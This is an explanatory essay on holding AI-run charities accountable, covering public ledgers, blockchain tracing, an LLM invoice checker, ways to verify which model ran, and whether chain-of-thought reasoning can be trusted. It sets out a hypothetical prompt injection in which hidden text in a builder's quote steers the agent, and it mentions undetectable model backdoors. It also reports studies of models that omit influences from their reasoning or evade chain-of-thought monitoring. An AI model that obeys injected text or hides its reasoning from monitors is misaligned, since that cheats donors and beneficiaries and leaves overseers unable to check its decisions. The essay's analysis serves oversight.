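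But for a charity, the case for removing central control altogether is weak. Neither the schools nor the children who use the kitchens hold tokens. If the token holders voted to buy cheaper, dangerous stoves, the trustees might be the only people with both a duty to object and the power to stop the payment. The charity could reduce the risk of trustees abusing that power by letting them delay or block a payment but not redirect it, and by making them publish the reason each time. Donors could then see how often the trustees overruled the agent and question them by name.

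## What a public transaction record shows and leaves out

Before donors can question a trustee by name, they have to notice something worth asking about. People who think open records are enough expect donors to find it in a public ledger, where anyone can see every payment. How well this works depends on how much of an organisation's conduct consists of payments and how much donors can learn from each one.

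### One gift in a pooled fund

Suppose the school-kitchen charity's AI agent keeps the fund's money in a treasury contract as stablecoins, tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a dollar each. The fund holds $90,000 when a donor sends it $10,000. A week later the agent pays $25,000 to a wallet it says belongs to a building firm. The wallet's owner sends the tokens to a cryptocurrency exchange, sells them and moves the dollars to a bank.

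Anyone can see on the ledger when the donor's address sent $10,000, and that the fund later sent $25,000 to another address, leaving $75,000.

Because gifts mix in the treasury, the ledger can't show whether the donor's $10,000 helped to pay the builder. The answer depends on the accounting rule, and the ledger is the same under every rule. Under "first in, first out", the $25,000 payment came entirely from the older $90,000. If all donors share the payment in proportion to their gifts, a tenth of it, $2,500, came from this donor. If a second donor then adds $25,000, spreading the spending over everyone who has ever given reduces the first donor's share to $2,000, since the fund has spent $25,000 out of $125,000. A "rolling charge", which divides each payment among the people who had given by then, keeps it at $2,500.

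Law Journals' *The Charity Commission for England and Wales v Framjee & ors* describes how an English court considered three rules for sharing out the money left in the Dove Trust, which had collected gifts for other charities through a website. According to the Charity Commission, the trust owed about £2 million to more than 1,800 charities and good causes but had only £700,000 available. Donors had named the charities they wanted to support, but that didn't show whose money was left. Civil Society's *Dove Trust charities will be paid a third* reports that the judge chose equal sharing because he thought it the fairest way to treat victims of "a common misfortune". The charities eventually got about 35p for each pound owed.

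Pooling causes more trouble when somebody has to prove where particular money went. Fabrizio D'Aloia said that fraudsters had taken about £2.5 million of cryptocurrency from him. He sued Bitkub, a Thai exchange, claiming that 46,291 of his stablecoins were among 400,000 that reached a customer's wallet there. In *D’Aloia v Persons Unknown*, the judge, Farnhill (2024), accepted that the law lets people trace stablecoins through a mixture, and didn't limit D'Aloia to the three rules. But after a five-day trial he found that D'Aloia hadn't shown that any of his coins reached the wallet, even though anyone could look up the transfers between wallets. This was partly because of D'Aloia's expert, whose evidence the judge called "chaotic and, ultimately, contradictory", according to Cooley's *D’Aloia v. Persons Unknown & Others*. A better expert might have succeeded, and there was some evidence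 that the company behind the stablecoin had records that would have helped.

Most donors to the kitchen fund don't need this kind of proof, because they can judge its spending as a whole. It would matter to a donor who gave $10,000 for one school, or to anyone who wanted a gift back after the money went missing.

The public trail ends at the exchange, because exchanges usually keep many customers' coins together and record who owns what in a private database. The ledger would show $25,000 going into the exchange, but only private records would show the bank transfer and whatever the builder bought with the money. In D'Aloia's case, the public learned from the judgment that Bitkub knew its customer's name and had noticed suspicious activity on her account.

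The trail can end even sooner if the charity itself sells its cryptocurrency. In 2022 an article in The Conversation warned that charities must either convert such gifts into dollars at once or risk a fall in their value. The total cryptocurrency market had just dropped from $2.85 trillion to $1.6 trillion in three months. Stablecoins remove most of that risk, but a builder who receives them will still have to convert them to pay workers in ordinary money.

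### Putting names to wallets

The donor may also want to know who owns the wallet that received the $25,000. Investigators use "attribution tags", which link a wallet address to a person, a company or a type of service. *Linking Cryptoasset Attribution Tags to Knowledge Graph Entities* (2025) explains that different sources may tag the same exchange under different names, which makes their tags hard to combine.

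Most wallets have no tag. *Modern Portfolio Theory in the Crypto-Wilderness* (2026) compared the richest 0.1 per cent of Ethereum accounts with one collection of tags, month by month. On average, about 23 per cent of the accounts had a tag, and the highest monthly figure was 35 per cent. Many of the tagged accounts belonged to exchanges and trading programs. A small building firm's wallet is probably even less likely to have a tag, though commercial databases may cover more addresses than this collection did.

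Investigators can extend a tag by working out which other addresses have the same owner. On Bitcoin, a single payment can draw on coins at several addresses, and the sender normally needs the private key to each. Investigators therefore assume that one person or company controls them all, a rule called the "multi-input heuristic". If one address belongs to a known exchange, they attribute the others to that exchange too.

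Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, tested the heuristic against lists of addresses that European cryptocurrency companies had to report by law. Among the reported addresses alone, it did fairly well, finding 71 per cent of the pairs that belonged to the same company and never merging two companies, although one large company accounted for much of this success. It did much worse when the researchers counted every address it had put in each group. Precision, roughly the share of a group that belonged together, was 0.36, and recall, the share of a company's addresses that the heuristic found, was 0.44. For some companies it failed almost completely.

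Commercial tracing can be more careful. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) checked the labels sold by Chainalysis, the largest tracing company, against records from three illegal services that police had seized. Chainalysis missed a lot in some cases, and its accuracy ranged from about 25 to 95 per cent. But when it named an owner, it was nearly always right, and fewer than 0.5 per cent of the labels were false positives. Three seized criminal services are a small and unusual sample, and the researchers found it hard to generalise when they added a second tracing company.

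These studies are of limited help to a donor. The multi-input rule doesn't apply to an ordinary Ethereum payment, which comes from one address. A tracing company might identify the exchange where the builder sold the tokens, but it would need the exchange's cooperation to learn the customer's name. The fund could more simply publish the name of everyone it pays and have each payee sign a message with their wallet's private key. Outsiders could then confirm that whoever controls the wallet accepts the published name. They could also look for the firm on a company register, but they still wouldn't know whether it had built anything.

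### Spending and conduct off the ledger

Even a complete record of one wallet can leave out some of an organisation's spending and income. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, has a corporate credit card. If the shop paid the card bill from a public treasury, one entry for $10,000 might cover hundreds of purchases. An agent can also open a second wallet in seconds. Outsiders might never connect it to the organisation if the agent asked some donors to send gifts there and never moved money between the two wallets.

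The ledger also leaves out debts, because a promise to pay isn't a transaction. It would show the kitchen fund's healthy-looking $75,000 even if the agent had signed contracts worth $120,000, and it wouldn't show that a builder had waited three months for payment.

Fraud can also look like ordinary business. Chainalysis, a company that specialises in analysing ledgers, says in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) that payments connected with some crimes are "virtually indistinguishable" from lawful ones. It added $8.7 billion in claims against the failed exchange FTX to its crime figures for 2022 only after a court had convicted FTX's former chief executive of fraud. If a specialist company needed a conviction to count those losses as crime, donors to a charity are unlikely to recognise fraud from a list of payments.

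Much of what an AI-run organisation does involves no payment. The kitchen fund's agent might ignore emails from schools in one district or tell a parent that a stove was safe when it wasn't. The ledger would not show either of these, or the agent's reasons for choosing one school over another.

### False information from outside

A treasury contract can act only on information that reaches the blockchain. If the fund promises another $25,000 once a kitchen serves 200 meals a day, a person or a system has to report the number of meals. Developers call a system that brings in outside information an oracle. In a common design, several computers fetch the number separately and a program combines their figures, so that a few dishonest operators can't change the result.

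*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that an oracle can confirm where information came from but not whether it is true. Suppose the headteacher's website reports 200 meals when the kitchen serves 40. Every computer reads the same figure, and the contract pays $25,000. The ledger then records the payment permanently and accurately, even though it should not have been made.

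A wholesaler's record of how much rice the school bought would be harder to fake than the headteacher's own figure, unless the wholesaler was part of the deception. But the fund would then depend on the wholesaler's honesty, which the public couldn't check on the ledger.

### A prototype that reads invoices

Raikar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain-Based Transparent Donation Platform with AI-Enhanced Invoice Verification*, tried to address this problem by having a language model examine a charity's invoices. As in Dosso and colleagues' escrow model, the contract pays out in stages. To claim payment for a stage, such as buying medical supplies, the charity uploads the supplier's invoice. Software extracts the invoice's text and passes it to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with the amount claimed and the supplier's address. The model checks whether the text contains that amount, gives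 the invoice a score from 0 to 100 and lists anything suspicious. The platform's administrators then vote, and if two-thirds approve, the contract pays the wallet named on the invoice.

The researchers tested six kinds of invoice, each supporting a claim for 5,000. A clean PDF scored 100 and a clean image 95, and the model recommended approving both. An invoice with a total below the claim scored 20 and one with no amount scored 15, and the model recommended rejecting both. A partly readable document scored 72 and a blurred image 68, so the model referred them to the administrators. The researchers saw no wrongful approvals.

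These results show that the model can compare a claim with a readable total and recognise unclear text. None of the six cases was a fake invoice with the right total, so the results don't show whether the model can detect a competent forgery. The paper claims significant improvements in detecting fraud compared with manual checks, but gives no figures for the comparison. It has not been peer-reviewed. The researchers ran the system on an Ethereum test network, where the coins have no monetary value, and they don't name any charity that took part.

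A forged invoice could get through quite easily. Someone at the charity could invent a supplier, type up an invoice for 5,000 and put their own wallet address on it. Because the text matches the claim, the model would probably score it no lower than the clean PDF. The administrators would see the same invoice beside a high score. They could phone the supplier or visit the clinic, but the design doesn't require either. If they approved the invoice, the contract would pay the forger directly.

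Raikar and colleagues consider fabricated invoices, and rely on the model and the administrators' vote to catch them, assuming that fewer than a third of the administrators are dishonest. But a forger doesn't need any dishonest administrators if the honest ones trust the model's score. In the tests, invoices that the model rejected never got enough votes, which the researchers take as a sign that its warnings influenced the administrators. A mistaken recommendation to approve might influence them just as much.

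The platform stores each invoice outside the blockchain and puts a digital fingerprint of the file on the ledger. Anyone with a copy can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered the file since the charity uploaded it, but an invoice that was fake when uploaded would also pass this check.

### Money delivered and good done

Even an honest payment to a named recipient can fail to reach that person. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in extreme poverty, described such a case in *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023). It normally pays people through SIM cards registered in their names with independent agents. In a dangerous part of the Democratic Republic of Congo, it let its own staff register the cards to spare families a long journey. Some of the staff kept the registered cards and put different ones in the families' phones.

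From August 2022 the charity sent payments under the right names, but the conspirators collected much of the money. They had also recruited colleagues in the audit team and the call centre, who suppressed complaints. By the charity's final count, about 1,900 families had lost payments. Just under $1.2 million was missing, or 0.8 per cent of what the charity delivered worldwide that year. Newly hired auditors found signs of the scheme in January 2023 while checking a different programme. The telephone company's payment records then confirmed that money had moved from the stolen SIM cards to other accounts.

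Payment records were very useful once the auditors knew what to look for. If GiveDirectly had used a public ledger, an outsider might have spotted hundreds of families' wallets being emptied into a few others. But the original payments would have looked correct, and the ledger couldn't have shown who was holding the phones.

Even if the right builder received the kitchen fund's $25,000 and finished the kitchen, children might not get any more meals. The school might have no money for a cook, or the kitchen might serve 200 lunches a day to children who already got lunch from a government programme. To find out whether the kitchen had added meals, somebody would have to visit the school and compare it with similar schools that had no new kitchen.

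### The privacy of people who receive help

Publishing individual payments would make some thefts easier to find, but it would also expose the people the charity is trying to help. Suppose the kitchen fund also gives 200 mothers $30 a month each. A shopkeeper who takes a payment from one of them learns her wallet address and can look up every grant she has received and everything she has spent from that wallet. A moneylender or a violent former partner who got the address could do the same.

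Leaving names off the ledger doesn't guarantee privacy. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes that research has shown pseudonymous addresses don't give strong anonymity, because deposits at exchanges and people's habits can identify their owners. A dishonest builder can avoid being identified by using several new wallets, but a mother with one phone and one wallet probably won't do that. A public ledger can therefore expose beneficiaries more than the people donors most need to check.

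European data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with a record that nobody can rewrite. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted final guidelines on blockchains in July 2026. Their main effect is that blockchain firms have to keep personal data off the chain, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026). Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports that the board rejected the idea that technical difficulties excuse anyone from complying.

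In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) also defended its preference for permissioned blockchains, which only approved participants can run, because they make it easier to identify who is responsible for what. Using them is a sensible way to protect beneficiaries, but many permissioned blockchains limit who can read them, and donors would then have to trust whoever has access.

Cryptography offers a partial solution. Allen and colleagues describe a borrower who proves that the credit score her bank gives her is above 700, without revealing the score or anything else in her file. A charity could similarly prove that each recipient is on a list of eligible families without publishing the list. Outsiders would still have to trust whoever compiled the list. The stolen SIM cards in Congo might well have passed a check like this, since they were in the names of eligible recipients.

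### What data would settle the question

To measure how much a public ledger captures, researchers would need the full books of a group of AI-run organisations with public treasuries, including bank and card statements, contracts, unpaid bills, complaints and the agents' logs. They could then work out what share of each organisation's spending appeared on the ledger and how many of its payees an outsider could have named. They would have to decide beforehand what counts as the organisation's conduct, because the ledger in the kitchen example covers the whole $25,000 payment but nothing that the builder did with it.

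The more useful test would measure how well the ledger exposes misconduct. One team of auditors could work from the ledger alone, while another had the full books and visited the kitchens. Donors could reasonably rely on the ledger for most purposes if the first team found nine out of ten of the serious problems that the second team found, but not if it found only two. With the organisations' consent, the researchers could also plant some forged invoices with correct totals, to see what both teams missed.

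The main obstacle would be getting access to the organisation's own records. Müller and colleagues could test the multi-input rule only because the law had required companies to report their addresses, and an AI-run organisation with something to hide is unlikely to share its records voluntarily.

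## Whether the published code is the system that decides

An AI-run charity that is willing to publish its accounts could also publish its code. The school-kitchen charity's treasury contract is already on the blockchain, and the charity could put the program that runs its AI agent on a public website. A donor who read both would know how the charity expected the agent to behave, but not whether the agent was running this code when it chose the builder. This is partly because the choice depends heavily on a language model, which another company may own and run.

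### The layers behind one decision

Suppose the agent pays a builder $2,000 for repairs. The smart contract holds the money and enforces the spending limit. An ordinary program gathers the quotes and sends them to the language model, along with written instructions, such as "choose the cheapest builder with a good safety record", and other data it has retrieved, perhaps emails from the school and notes on earlier jobs. The model processes this text using its weights, the numbers set during training, and produces a builder's name. The program then turns that answer into a payment request.

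The charity controls the contract, the program and the instructions, so it can publish them. It can also publish some of the data, but may have to withhold personal details and builders' confidential price quotes. If it uses an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, but the provider of a closed model keeps its weights secret and may add its own hidden instructions.

A change to any of these layers could send the job to a different builder. If someone added "prefer firms we have used before" to the instructions, the treasury contract would not change, and the ledger would show an ordinary payment.

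### How a contract changes but keeps its address

Nobody can normally edit a contract's code once it is on a blockchain, so donors can rely on a published spending limit. Developers often get round this restriction with a "proxy", a contract that holds the money and passes each request to another contract containing the rules. To change the rules, an administrator writes a new contract and points the proxy at it. An administrator could raise the limit on a single payment from $2,000 to $50,000 in this way, and donors would still send money to the same address.

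Developers have good reasons to do this, since they need to fix bugs and a DAO's members may vote for new rules. But a donor then needs to know both what the contract's code does today and who can change it. Allen and colleagues note that trusted signers often control DAO treasuries, and that many DAOs have security councils that can overturn votes.

Similar doubts apply to the Ethereum upgrade that lets an owner limit an agent's spending, because the owner can later replace the code that sets the limit. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) also cites a security analysis which found that combining this upgrade with an older standard for programmable accounts allows some attacks that neither would allow alone.

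Donors can protect themselves fairly well against changes to a contract because each change appears on the ledger. The charity could also build in a delay of, say, seven days before new rules take effect, to give donors time to withdraw money held in escrow. But a change to the program, the instructions or the model does not appear on the ledger unless somebody records it there.

### Why a hosted model is hard to pin down

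Providers regularly replace their models with newer versions, and a customer may not notice. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint on checking hosted models, lists ways a provider could also cut costs without telling anyone: sending requests to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely, ignoring the earlier part of a long conversation, or reusing an answer to a similar question. *VeriLLM* (2025) adds that a host might alter customers' prompts to suit its commercial aims. These warnings about what providers could do don't show how often they do it.

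Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same input. Providers usually have the model choose each word partly at random, but they can make the choice repeatable by fixing a starting number called a seed. Rounding is harder to control. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Allen and colleagues explain that the chips that run language models may add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware, the software and the scheduling of the work. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model chooses when two are almost equally likely. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that one changed word then affects everything the model writes after it.

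An auditor who reran the kitchen agent's decision might therefore get a different builder even if the charity had been honest. Some methods allow for small numerical differences, but Song says they work only if the auditor has the weights, the full input and the seed. A customer of a closed model has only the part of the input that it wrote.

### Publishing a fingerprint

The easiest safeguard is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, like those the invoice-checking platform put on the ledger. The charity runs a file through a standard formula that produces a short string of characters, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. This works for a model of any size because the formula only has to read the file once.

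A fingerprint is also useful when the charity wants to keep its instructions private for a while, because builders who knew the exact wording might write their quotes to exploit it. The charity could publish the fingerprint in January and the instructions in June, and donors could then confirm that nobody had rewritten the instructions in between.

Donors still have to trust the charity to run the file it fingerprinted. Allen and colleagues explain that a ledger entry recording a model's answer to a question doesn't prove that the model produced that answer. If the model is closed, outsiders couldn't even check the fingerprint, because they wouldn't have the file. The fingerprint might still help a court that later ordered the provider to hand the file over.

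### Attestation by secure hardware

An attestation is a signed statement from secure hardware that identifies the program the hardware is running. The charity, or a company it hires, loads the agent's program into a protected part of a computer. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A donor's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published code. If the computer also runs an open-weight model, the attestation can cover the weights.

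Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential computing reduced the amount of work a machine could do by about 1 to 3 per cent if engineers set it up well, and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. It left the usable memory unchanged, so a model that fits on a machine without the protection should also fit with it. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which gives them an interest in the technology. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that, on an older chip, responses took about 21 per cent longer with a model of 7 billion parameters (weights) and 27 to 30 per cent longer with one of 30 billion.

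Donors have to trust the chip's security and its manufacturer, and they also have to worry about whoever operates the machine. Allen and colleagues describe a "rollback" attack, in which the operator interrupts a program and restarts it from an earlier saved state. If the kitchen agent learned in June that a builder had used unsafe wiring, the operator could restore its memory from May. The attestation would still be valid because the program hadn't changed. Several protected machines can guard against this by keeping a shared count of each other's updates. A public blockchain can also help, though researchers have found that developers often connect protected machines to blockchains incorrectly.

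An attestation of the agent's program doesn't cover a model that runs somewhere else. If the program calls a closed model over the internet, secure hardware can confirm which question the program sent and which answer it received. Only the provider can show how the answer was produced, by running the model on its own secure hardware and sharing the attestation.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to trust a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights but can keep them hidden. When a request arrives, the provider runs the model and turns every step of the calculation into equations. It then produces a proof that some set of intermediate results satisfies all the equations and leads from the input to the answer. The verifier's software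 checks the equations at random points that the provider couldn't have predicted, so a false calculation has only a negligible chance of passing.

The equations use whole numbers that wrap round after reaching a limit, like hours on a clock. On a seven-hour clock, 3 + 5 equals 1, so someone could cheat by presenting 1 as the true sum. Solberg's system, Sable, prevents this by proving that every number stays below its limit of about two billion.

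Sable proved all the steps of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters, for a text of 4,096 tokens (here, words or parts of words, not a DAO's voting tokens). The proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents. Across Sable's tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. If the kitchen charity's agent made 2,000 decisions of this length a day, proving them all would cost about $128 a day and require three processors. Proving only the ten largest each day would cost about 64 cents.

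Proving a model's output has become much faster. In 2025, *DiFR* repeated an estimate that an earlier system, zkLLM, would need 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion parameters. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, so using it as a baseline exaggerates the improvement. In Solberg's own comparison, which is fairer, Sable was 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. Speed also depends heavily on the tools. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested another system, DeepProve, on ordinary processors, and it took almost nine minutes to prove 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters.

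Sable has serious drawbacks. It isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so it suits only open-weight models. Each 4,096-token proof is about 135 megabytes, far too large for a treasury contract to check before it releases a payment. The proof also covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, whose first choice of token matched the original's 86.3 per cent of the time on a standard sample of text. The charity would have to use this version for its real decisions, or the proof would be about a different system. The loss of quality may be tolerable, as the whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

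FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it has produced proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for any one token. This is probably the largest model for which anyone has both produced proofs and reported the speed. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies its method to the still larger DeepSeek-V3, but only to illustrate the design. Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary system takes to read the same prompt. By default, each proof covers only one token of the answer, which might be enough to confirm a yes or no, but not a page of reasons for choosing a builder.

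Anyone relying on a proof must trust the underlying mathematics and the software. FlashProve's developers used a proof-checking program to verify the mathematics of their protocol, but they have only tested the code that implements it. The proof also covers only the model, so the charity would still need something like an attestation to show that the agent's program sent the model all the quotes and followed its answer.

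### Checking only a sample

Researchers have tried to reduce the computation required by checking randomly chosen parts of a calculation. Ten random checks will miss the errors about 0.1 per cent of the time if half the work is wrong, and about 35 per cent of the time if a tenth is wrong. A dishonest provider could keep making new proofs in secret until the checks happened to fall only on correct parts. To prevent this, Song's default design uses 315 checks.

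Even then, a provider could do just under half of the work wrongly and still pass, because Song set the default threshold at half. Song argues that the most likely kinds of cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model, would affect nearly all the work. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as many checks. Song measured a full proof only on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, where it took about seven and a half minutes.

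*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method, in which the provider commits to every intermediate result and the verifier checks each step along one random path back through the model. Making the commitment for Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The guarantee is weaker. Allen and colleagues say the method works well against a provider that quietly substitutes another model, but researchers haven't shown that it can stop one that invents intermediate results. Donors worried about deliberate fraud therefore shouldn't rely on it, though it might be enough for those worried about cost-cutting.

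### Deposits and disputes

Another approach is to assume that an answer is correct unless somebody objects. In the usual procedure, as Allen and colleagues describe it, whoever runs the model puts down a deposit and posts the answer on a blockchain. For a fixed period, anyone else who has put down a deposit can post a different answer. Each side has recorded fingerprints of its calculation at every step, and a smart contract compares the two records at the halfway point. If they match, the mistake is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. The contract keeps halving the disputed part until one step remains, which takes about 40 rounds for a trillion steps. It then computes that step itself, and the side that got it wrong loses its deposit.

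This takes little computation if nobody objects, because nobody has to construct a proof. Blockchain companies already use the method for ordinary transactions, but it is harder to apply to large models, partly because updating the fingerprint after every change to the computer's memory takes too long. Allen and colleagues describe several newer designs and leave open which adds the least overhead. Rounding is a problem here too, since two computers that both run the model correctly may get different results. A system called Verde makes every computer add numbers in the same order, while another, TAO, accepts answers that differ by no more than normal rounding would explain.

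The method depends on at least one honest person having the weights and the input, rerunning the decision and objecting in time. It therefore doesn't suit a closed model. The deposit also has to be larger than the profit from cheating, since an owner who wanted to steer a $25,000 contract to a friend might accept losing $1,000. The charity would have to hold back each payment until the period for objections ended, because taking the deposit wouldn't recover money that a builder had already spent.

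### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording this evidence on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, where a donor or supplier can look up an unfamiliar AI agent. The standard's identity registry gives each agent a unique token linked to a description. The reputation registry holds feedback from others, and the validation registry records the results of checks on the agent's work. The kitchen charity could register its agent, link to the agent's code and post the result of each attestation or proof.

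The registries have run on Ethereum's main network since 29 January 2026. By 1 September, Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of 13 technical standards for AI agents are marked "Final", though developers often adopt a standard before it reaches that stage.

The number of registrations is a poor measure of how many working agents there are. On some blockchains, almost every address had registered a single agent. Shen and colleagues think people may have done this in the hope of receiving free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses had registered an average of 33.5 agents each. The feedback is also hard to trust, because an agent's owner can easily create new addresses and use them to praise the agent. The 505,567 entries came from only 21,872 addresses, and a single address had written all the feedback on one blockchain, Gnosis.

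The validation registry matters most for checking whether the published code is what runs. But Shen and colleagues measured only the other two registries, which they describe as the ones with activity on the ledger. An owner can also sell an identity token together with the feedback attached to it, so a buyer could acquire a well-reviewed agent's identity and run a different model under it. Shen and colleagues suggest requiring a deposit to register, or accepting validations only from secure hardware. Either would make a false record more expensive to create, although a buyer could still benefit from an old record.

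### A valid proof of a bad decision

Suppose a builder sends the kitchen agent a quote containing a line of white-on-white text instructing the model to treat the builder's safety record as excellent, and the agent hires the builder. An attestation would correctly confirm that the published program was running, and a zero-knowledge proof that the promised model made the choice. Under a deposit scheme, an honest challenger would rerun the decision, get the same answer and have no grounds to object.

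Allen and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which a loan applicant alters a bank statement, and suggest having an oracle fetch the statement directly from the bank. Fetching a quote from its source wouldn't work, because the builder writes it. Song, too, says the *FlashProve-Next* design isn't meant to ensure that information from outside sources is true.

The fault could also lie in the model. Allen and colleagues say that, even with access to the weights, nobody has a generally effective way to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted during training. If the model had a backdoor, a fingerprint would prove only that the charity was using the same flawed model as everyone else.

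Proof of what ran would still help an investigation. If the agent had hired a firm owned by a trustee's sister, the charity couldn't blame a secret change of model, and investigators could rerun the model on the same input with her firm's quote removed. But the proof wouldn't show whether the agent had chosen the firm for its price, its safety record or a flattering sentence in its quote.

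## Whether the system's reasons can be recovered

If the kitchen charity refuses a school's grant request, the school will want to know why. Proof of which model made the decision won't help much, because nobody can find the reason by inspecting the model.

Someone could follow every multiplication that led a language model to refuse a school's application and still not know whether the school's size had mattered. In an older kind of program, a programmer might have written a line refusing every school with fewer than 50 pupils, and anyone who found that line would know why the program turned down a school with 40. A language model has no such line. Its developers adjust billions of weights, a little at a time, until the model predicts text well and produces answers that score highly. The same weights that it uses to judge an application also help it write recipes and correct French. When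 the model judges an application, the computer turns the words into numbers and combines them with the weights in layer after layer to produce a score for each possible next word.

The ordinary program around the model may contain readable rules, such as one that returns incomplete applications. Reasons are harder to recover for the decisions the charity leaves to the model, which probably include most of the ones people would want explained.

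### Logs, explanations and causes

Suppose the agent refuses a school with 60 pupils in the Northfield district. Its log of actions shows that it opened the application at 9.02, looked up the address and sent the refusal at 9.04. In its chain of thought, the text the model writes before it answers, the agent wrote that a kitchen for so few pupils would cost too much per meal. But the real cause may be the district, and the model might have approved an identical school in the next one.

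An unfalsified log shows what the agent did. The chain of thought is more text from the same model, and may or may not describe how the model reached its answer. The cause of a decision on an application depends on what would have happened if the application had been different, which no log records. If a charity published its agent's "full reasoning", readers could easily mistake that explanation for the cause.

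Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a model's chain of thought can fail to show how it reached its answer. The model may settle on an answer first and then produce a plausible justification. It may need to write something to reach the answer, because writing gives it room for more computation, but the words may not describe that computation. Or the choice and order of the words may carry information that a human reader wouldn't notice. No single test detects all of these. Researchers can look for invented justifications by planting an influence on the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. They can test whether the text matters at all by altering it and seeing whether the answer changes. They can look for hidden information by rewording the text and seeing whether the model does worse.

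### Planting a hint

In the best-known study of this kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a sign that the user favoured a particular answer. If the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude's did 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more complete.

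Both models are now old. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions, and got rates from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training mattered more than its size. The choice of model therefore matters for an organisation that wants outsiders to be able to follow its agent's reasoning. Small differences in the rates are not a reliable guide, because when Young classified the same 10,276 answers by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

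Another of Young's results is more worrying for the refused school. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. The school would normally receive only the final answer, as a refusal letter. A regulator who could read the chain of thought might see an influence that the letter had left out.

Models also give unreliable explanations without artificial, planted hints. Researchers can test for this with pairs of contradictory claims, for example by asking a model whether one river is longer than another and then asking the reverse. A model that answers yes to both, with a sensible-looking argument each time, can't be relying on a consistent view of the rivers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such inconsistencies and found that models trained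 to reason at length did better than others, but still weren't entirely reliable.

A good record of choosing schools wouldn't show that the charity's agent explained its choices accurately. *RFEval* (2026) gave models reasoning that argued for a wrong answer and checked whether their answers followed it. A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how much its answers depended on its stated reasoning.

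### The newest models

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence for this came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

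The finding may matter little for an honest charity, which has no reason to give its agent such an instruction. It matters more to a regulator investigating an owner with something to hide, because the owner writes the agent's instructions. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

Other developers have reported similar difficulties. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three companies published a set of tests covering all the ways a chain of thought can mislead, and they want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw text. Developers have some good reasons to keep it private, because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous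 information.

A charity that rents a closed model might never hold the raw text of the model's reasoning. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill would require the owner of an AI-run company to keep whatever the owner or the company received or produced, but that wouldn't cover reasoning that stayed with the model's provider.

Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its work before it produces any text, although OpenAI hasn't clearly confirmed this. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

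### How much an explanation helps

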